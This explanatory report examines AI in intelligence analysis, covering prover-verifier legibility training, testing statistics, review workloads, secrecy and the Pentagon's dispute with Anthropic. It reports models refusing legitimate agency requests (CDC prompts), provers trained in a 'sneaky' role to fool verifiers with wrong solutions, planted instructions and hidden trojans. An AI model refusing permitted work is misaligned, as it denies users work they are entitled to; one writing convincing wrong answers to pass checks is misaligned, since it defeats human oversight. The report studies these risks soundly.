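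For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI researchers first trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors with these highly optimised solutions as with less optimised ones.

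The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. Each round had two stages:

1. They trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned them for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

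Each new verifier trained on the deceptive solutions from the previous round. Over the rounds, the prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. People also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, even though training used only the small verifier's ratings. The method depended on the size gap between the two models. Training became unstable when the verifier was made much smaller, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check.

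By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the original model's. But the model's accuracy rose only half as much as it did when training rewarded correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60 per cent accuracy for the checkable model and 80 per cent for the model rewarded only for correctness, which means the checkable model got twice as many problems wrong.

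A less accurate model can be the better choice if people catch more of its mistakes. In this invented example, reviewers accept every correct answer. They catch half of the errors when answers are hard to check and 90 per cent when answers are easy to check.

| Per 100 answers | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, hard to check | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Less accurate, checkable | 60 | 4 | 36 |

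The checkable model lets through six fewer wrong answers but leaves 26 more answers to redo. An agency might accept the extra work for an assessment that could lead to sanctions, but not for background notes.

The agency might not have to choose between accuracy and understanding. Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, trained one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions so they were easier to check. In their tests on school mathematics, the solver got 57.0 per cent right and the rewritten solutions scored 56.9 per cent. A model they trained with a version of the original game got 22.3 per cent. They call a rewrite "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, which is a much weaker requirement than describing how the solver reached it.

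Kim and Lee's result is promising but preliminary. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also note that the model in the ordinary game had no space to work through a problem before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. A skilled rewriter can also make a wrong answer look well argued. Kim and Lee penalised the rewriter during training for making wrong answers unusually convincing, but they could do that only because they knew the right answers.

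All this work depends on known answers. An agency could find them for simple questions about documents, such as whether a company register gives March as the founding date, but not in time for a question about a foreign leader's plans. Rewarding a model only for satisfying its readers would be a poor substitute. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, it eventually learned to write convincing wrong answers, and they ended each round once the prover's accuracy had fallen below 20 per cent. A summariser trained only on analysts' approval could likewise learn to write convincing but wrong summaries.

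A mathematical proof also contains everything a reader needs to check it, whereas an intelligence summary depends on sources that may be mistaken or dishonest.

### The case for relying on performance

Alex London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argued in 2019 that hospitals should care more about whether an AI system performs reliably in a well-defined use than about whether anyone can explain it. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that researchers still don't fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use both because studies and long experience have shown that they work. Plausible theories about how the body works have also led doctors to give harmful treatments.

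Human judgement is partly opaque too. When an experienced analyst acts on intuition, the reasons she later writes down may not be what prompted the intuition. If agencies accept her judgement, it seems inconsistent to reject a more accurate system because its reasons are hidden. Cohen and colleagues also cite research in which opaque systems reduced people's mistakes in judging risk and spotting manipulated media.

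This is a strong argument against requiring a faithful account of how a conclusion came about, since agencies cannot get one from people either, but a weaker argument against requiring evidence. A reviewer can check the analyst's written case against the manifest and the company register, whatever first made the analyst suspicious. The reviewer can check a case written by software in the same way, as long as it cites real sources.

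### The records of human and AI forecasters

Analysts' accuracy can be measured when their judgements are specific enough to score. In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated and good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Senior analysts did better at this than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, as events they considered likely happened more often than their probabilities implied. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

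An AI system would therefore have to meet a high standard to replace these analysts. However, the study covers only one country's analysts and only forecasts whose outcomes could be established. A good average over many questions does not show how well the same analysts would forecast a surprise attack.

Language models are also building track records in forecasting. ForecastBench, a public test, uses questions about events that have not yet happened, so the answers can't be in the models' training data. In results from October 2025, human forecasters chosen for their outstanding records still beat the best language models, though the gap had been narrowing. Newer models may have closed it.

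Comparing such results directly with the Canadian ones would be a mistake, because the questions differ in difficulty. A perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a Brier score of about 0.05 (lower is better) on events she gives a 5 per cent chance, but 0.25 on even chances, however well she understands them. To compare its analysts with the AI system, an agency would have to give both the same questions at the same time, with the same information. Public questions would not show how well a model handles secret reporting about someone who is trying to mislead it.

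### What 300 successful tests show

Suppose an agency tests a system 300 times and finds no failures. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time would get through 300 independent tests without a failure with a probability of:

> 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5 per cent

The agency can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. At a rate just under that limit, a system that processes 10,000 items a day would fail almost 100 times a day. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in the original 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

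The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 reports describe only 30 events, and the system handles either all ten reports about an event correctly or none of them, the agency has only 30 independent tests and the limit rises to 9.5 per cent.

Rare events are a more serious problem. If one container in 100 holds missile parts, a random sample of 300 will include about three such containers. Software that catches all three could still miss up to 63 per cent of such containers in general, at the same level of confidence. The agency can add known past cases to the test, but these involve only smugglers who were caught, and the ones who escaped may have used different methods.

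Adversaries can also choose which cases the software faces. A failure rate of 1 per cent applies to the material the testers used. If the software always fails on a certain kind of false label, a smuggler who finds out can put that label on every shipment. Every shipment will then get past the software, even though the test result was accurate. Drug trials do not face this problem in the same way, because the disease is not an adversary looking for ways to defeat them. Matheny made a similar point in the Defense One article when he called current methods "brittle". Their designers had not built them to withstand adversaries who spend billions trying to defeat them.

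Testers can imitate such an adversary, but their results depend on how hard they try. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers solely to fool their verifiers. With the amount of training the researchers allowed, these attacks exposed no weakness in one of the larger verifiers after the first round. Two of the attacks kept defeating a smaller verifier until the fourth round. The researchers acknowledge that their tests were far from complete, so a more determined attacker might have beaten the larger verifier too.

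The wait for outcomes also limits the record. An office whose forecasts produce 60 clear outcomes a year would need five years to collect 300. By then the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times, and the early results would be for a system the office no longer used. Testing forecasts also takes more data than pass-or-fail testing. If a system gave 50 events a 70 per cent probability and 35 of them happened, the true rate could plausibly be from about 57 to 83 per cent. That range runs from near the bottom of "likely" on the intelligence community's scale into "very likely".

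### Which tasks need reasons as well

A track record can be enough when a task produces many similar cases, testers can quickly find out the correct answers, and users can recover from a mistake. As these conditions weaken, the analyst needs to see more of the evidence behind each output.

| Task | Can a track record be enough? | What else the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Translating or transcribing routine material | Yes, for the languages and types of recording tested | The original for any important passage |
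| Detecting common objects in images | Yes, in the conditions tested | The image |
| Ranking messages | Only for what it flags | Regular searches for what it missed |
| Screening structured records | Sometimes | An interpretable model, if one is as accurate |
| Summarising reports | Rarely | The source passage beside each claim |
| Forecasting frequent public events | Yes, as one input | The record for similar questions |
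| Judging intentions or warning of rare events | No | Evidence, assumptions and alternatives |

Random checks are a poor way to find what a ranking system has missed. The detector described earlier left 94,910 messages unread, including five relevant ones. If analysts read 300 of the unread messages at random and found nothing relevant, they could conclude only that fewer than about 940 relevant messages remained, when the whole collection contained just 100. A better check is to search the unread messages by another method, such as a list of names from a new human source.

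The same task can also need more checking as its consequences grow. An analyst can use a translation from opaque software to decide whether an intercepted conversation deserves attention. But if that conversation becomes the main evidence that Sylvania plans to invade, a linguist should listen to the recording, however accurate the software is on average.

An opaque system can still contribute to the hardest judgements by helping an analyst decide where to look. If 30 of the shipping software's last 100 comparable flags were right, that record justifies spending an afternoon on the pumps, but not claiming that they are for a missile programme, because on that record alone the claim would probably be wrong. The analyst has to support the claim with the manifest, the buyer's ownership records or a source who knows what the pumps are for. Her assessment can also mention the flag and the software's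 record.

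## How do speed and secrecy limit testing and review?

AI drafts reports far faster than people can check the claims against their sources, and secrecy rules limit who can see those sources, label test data or repeat a test. Agencies that buy commercial models also depend on companies that may replace or withdraw those models.

### The case for moving fast

In June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said his agency would "take smart risks", experiment and "course correct as we go" (Collins). He argues that no approach is free of risk, so "we have to be aggressive" (DiMolfetta). His deputy, Michael Ellis, has warned that China has made significant technological gains (The Decoder).

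The volume of data is a stronger reason to hurry. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an NSA programme identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages so that analysts can find the relevant fraction of millions of intercepted communications. Without the software, nobody would read most of those messages. If a million arrived each day and a linguist needed 30 seconds to judge each one, the agency would need more than 1,000 linguists to keep up.

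Ratcliffe's plan to correct course depends on the agency finding out when it has made a mistake. A linguist can often spot a bad translation within minutes, but the agency may not learn for years that it misjudged a foreign leader's intentions. The agency can therefore take risks more safely with translation and search than with finished assessments, however fast China is moving. Haste could also help an adversary, since planted instructions and false documents are most dangerous to systems that nobody has tested against them.

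### Where the time goes

The Cipher Brief article argues that AI has sped up some parts of intelligence work but not others. An analyst may receive machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sources, or for managers to approve the product. The author wants leaders to redesign these steps along with the technology.

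The article gives no measurements, but a simple example supports its argument. Suppose an assessment takes ten hours to draft and 40 hours to coordinate, validate and approve. If AI cuts the drafting to one hour, the total falls from 50 hours to 41, a saving of 18 per cent. Faster drafting can also lengthen the wait for review. If an office can review eight drafts a day but receives ten, it will have a backlog of 40 after 20 working days, and each new draft will wait five days.

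Cybersecurity teams have already run into this problem. Some participants in a trial of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), an article on the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. The contractor Booz Allen said that one analyst using the model reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that once took a larger team months. Anthropic expects verification to become the bottleneck and advises managers to set aside more staff for it.

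The participants counted the vulnerabilities themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many the participants have fixed. Intelligence reviewers may face a harder job. A tester can often confirm a software flaw by exploiting it, but reviewers have no such test for a claim about a foreign leader's plans.

### How many errors reviewers can catch

Suppose an agency's AI drafts 200 reports a day and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 67 hours a day, or just over eight full-time reviewers. Twenty minutes may not be enough, because a reviewer checking a report with 40 claims would have 30 seconds for each.

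An agency with one reviewer might check one report in ten, chosen at random. If 2 per cent of the reports are faulty, there are four faulty reports a day, and the reviewer can expect to catch:

> 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 faulty reports a day

This assumes that she recognises every fault she sees. On about 65 per cent of days she would find nothing wrong, so she might think the system is better than it is. Over 20 working days she would catch about eight faulty reports and miss 72.

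Random checks are more useful for measuring a system than for catching its mistakes. After those 20 days, the reviewer would have checked 400 reports and found about eight faults. The agency could then estimate a fault rate of 2 per cent, with a plausible range of about 1 to 4 per cent, and decide whether to keep using the system.

The agency could prevent more harm with the same staff by changing how it chooses reports to review. The last row of the table is based on a hypothetical second AI system that flags 75 per cent of faulty reports and 10 per cent of sound ones.

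| Reports the reviewer checks | Number a day | Faulty reports caught, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 20 | 0.4 |
| Those with the most serious consequences | 20 | 0.4, if they are no more often faulty than the rest |
| Those a second AI system flags | About 23 | 3 |

In this example, choosing what to check by its consequences catches the faults most likely to lead to mistaken sanctions or a missed attack, though it doesn't catch more faults overall. The second AI system catches many more faults if it doesn't share the first system's weaknesses.

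The agency cannot always predict which reports will matter. A routine note about Sylvania's industrial pumps might seem unimportant until an analyst cites it in an assessment of the country's missile programme. The agency could require a person to check any AI-written note before an analyst cites it in finished intelligence. It should also keep checking some reports at random. Otherwise it would not know how many faults remained in the unchecked reports, and an adversary who worked out how the agency chose which reports to check could plant false material where nobody would look.

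### Agents that take several steps

An agent gives the reviewer more to check, because it carries out several steps before anyone looks. If each step is right 98 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that a ten-step task contains no mistake is:

> 0.98¹⁰ = 0.82

Nearly one task in five would therefore contain a mistake. If the agent confused two firms with similar names at the third step, the later steps would still be consistent with one another, so the final report might look sound.

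Checking every step would use up much of the time that the agent saved. Requiring a person's approval only for steps that are expensive or hard to undo would be more practical. The agent could search shipping records by itself, but it would need permission to request satellite time or send a cable to an embassy. This approval rule would not catch an agent that wrongly dropped a promising lead, because the agent would never ask for permission. Reviewers would therefore also need to check a sample of the tasks that ended without a request.

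### Labelling and repeating tests in secret

A technology company can pay thousands of people online to label images. Dean Souleles, a former technology adviser at ODNI, has pointed out that intelligence agencies can't crowdsource this work. Only people with the right clearance can label classified images. If each image takes a minute and two people label it to catch mistakes, 10,000 images take 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of one analyst's time. The agency may need the same analyst to review reports.

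Outside researchers can't repeat a classified test or look for mistakes in it. Readers of the West Point study could work out from its published figures that the claim about rejected advice was doubtful. If an agency made a similar error in a secret evaluation, only the few people with access could find it.

Secrecy does help testing in one way, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. A high score on a well-guarded test may therefore be better evidence of ability than a high score on a public one.

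Secrecy also prevents suppliers from seeing how their products fail. The Defense Department uses Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California states that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts and does not run or supervise its evaluations. The company can respond to feedback, but only after someone in the department notices a fault and describes it without revealing secrets.

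### Sources the analyst cannot see

Agencies divide their most sensitive information into compartments, each open only to people with specific approval. Suppose a summariser can read a compartmented report from a human source in Sylvania's defence ministry, but the analyst using it can't. If the summary includes the report's details, it may expose the source. If it leaves the report out, it may mislead the analyst. If it gives the report's conclusion without describing the source, she can't meet ICD 203's requirement to describe the source's access and motives.

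The analyst may also not know whether two reports that call the buyer of the pumps a front company came from the same person. An agency could give each source a random code to show the analyst when two reports share a source. However, someone who collected enough reports with the same code might work out who the source was. It would be safer for the analyst to ask a colleague with access whether the reports were independent.

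A detailed explanation can also expose how an agency collects intelligence. Suppose the shipping software flagged the pumps mainly because of an intercepted phone call, and the United States wants another government to stop the ship. A faithful explanation would reveal that the NSA can listen to that phone. An explanation that mentioned only the route and the low price would protect that secret but mislead the other government. The United States would do better to say that some of the evidence is secret and have someone who has seen all the evidence confirm the stated confidence level.

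### What agencies can inspect in a commercial model

An agency can usually test how a closed commercial model behaves, but it may not be able to inspect the weights. According to the same court order, the Defense Department and its cloud providers test a new Claude model before the department puts it into use. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with set baselines and human responses.

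The model does not change after it is installed. Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down, and can only supply a replacement. An Anthropic executive said this in a declaration that the government did not rebut. It may not apply to models that agencies use through other services.

A fixed model can still become less reliable as the world changes. It will have no information about a company founded after its training unless someone supplies it. Replacing the model can introduce new errors, even when the new one scores higher overall. Suppose the old model answers 450 of 500 test questions correctly and the new one answers 460. The new model may have corrected 30 mistakes and introduced 20, some of them on subjects where analysts had learned to trust the old one. Testers should therefore compare the two models question by question as well as on average.

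Models may also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. An intelligence analyst could have the same trouble when asking about nerve agents, so an agency's tests should include sensitive questions from real work.

A supplier's terms of use can prohibit tasks that its model can perform. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing these terms. Foreign intelligence analysts could work within them, but a dispute over the terms still threatened the analysts' access to the model.

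### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department moved to exclude the company as a supply chain risk. The order gave the department six months to phase Claude out. Other agencies cut off access much sooner, and the Treasury did so within about a week. The dispute directly affects the department's intelligence agencies, which include the NSA and NGA.

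The department argues that it can't depend on a supplier that might interfere with an operation. A government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told a court that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" if it objected to the department's actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who writes for a think tank that supports the department, sees a danger in relying on an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. Ellis also said that the CIA won't let companies dictate how it uses their technology, according to The Decoder.

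Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its own product, Claude, which it did not consider reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The courts have disagreed, partly because the department used two statutes. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled one of the two designations unlawful. The court noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

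On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could, in theory, supply altered updates. It also cited two past episodes, in which the model declined queries from one agency's researchers and the company described a possible operation as a breach of its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

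On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*), but it had apparently not decided by the start of December 2026, so the designation still stood. At the same time, Anthropic was supplying a newer version of Mythos to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams, according to unwire.hk.

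The majority's concern about altered updates applies to any company that trains the models it sells, so changing suppliers would not remove the risk. Testing each new model before use offers more protection, although a hidden trojan might pass the tests. The government can also interrupt supply itself, as Treasury users found. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials warned that the appeals ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI and feared it would discourage developers from setting safeguards.

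### Ways to keep testing and supply dependable

Agencies could share test sets so that each does not have to label its own data from scratch. If the data are too sensitive to share, the agency that holds them could run another agency's system on them and return only the scores. IARPA's TrojAI programme tested research teams' software in a similar way. Its results were uneven from round to round, which suggests that agencies would also need to replace the test sets regularly.

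Outside evaluators with security clearances could check an agency's methods without making them public. Clearing them only after a new model arrives could take too long. Anthropic waited 18 months for the clearance that allowed it to support classified projects, and a supplier might replace its model several times in that time. Agencies would therefore need evaluators who already have clearance. They would also have to make sure that each approval covers what they need to know about a model. Claude received some of the government's highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified work, but those do not show that its summaries are accurate.

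Freezing a model's version keeps test results relevant for longer. The installed Claude Gov models are already frozen until a new model replaces them, but their known faults also remain until then. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would let analysts find new mistakes before they lost the old model. Freezing a version does not help if the government orders its removal.

Using several suppliers offers some protection against that. By May 2026 the Defense Department had agreed to use models and services from eight companies other than Anthropic on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. It could therefore exclude Anthropic without giving up AI. But the military still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after talks with the company collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's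 *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Each additional supplier also adds testing work. If an agency tested eight suppliers' models on five tasks, and each supplier replaced its model three times a year, the agency would need 120 rounds of testing annually. If each round involved 300 answers that took 20 minutes each to check, the work would take 12,000 hours, or a year's work for six to seven full-time staff. Keeping two tested suppliers for each task would reduce this to 30 rounds and 3,000 hours, and would still leave the agency a backup if it lost one.
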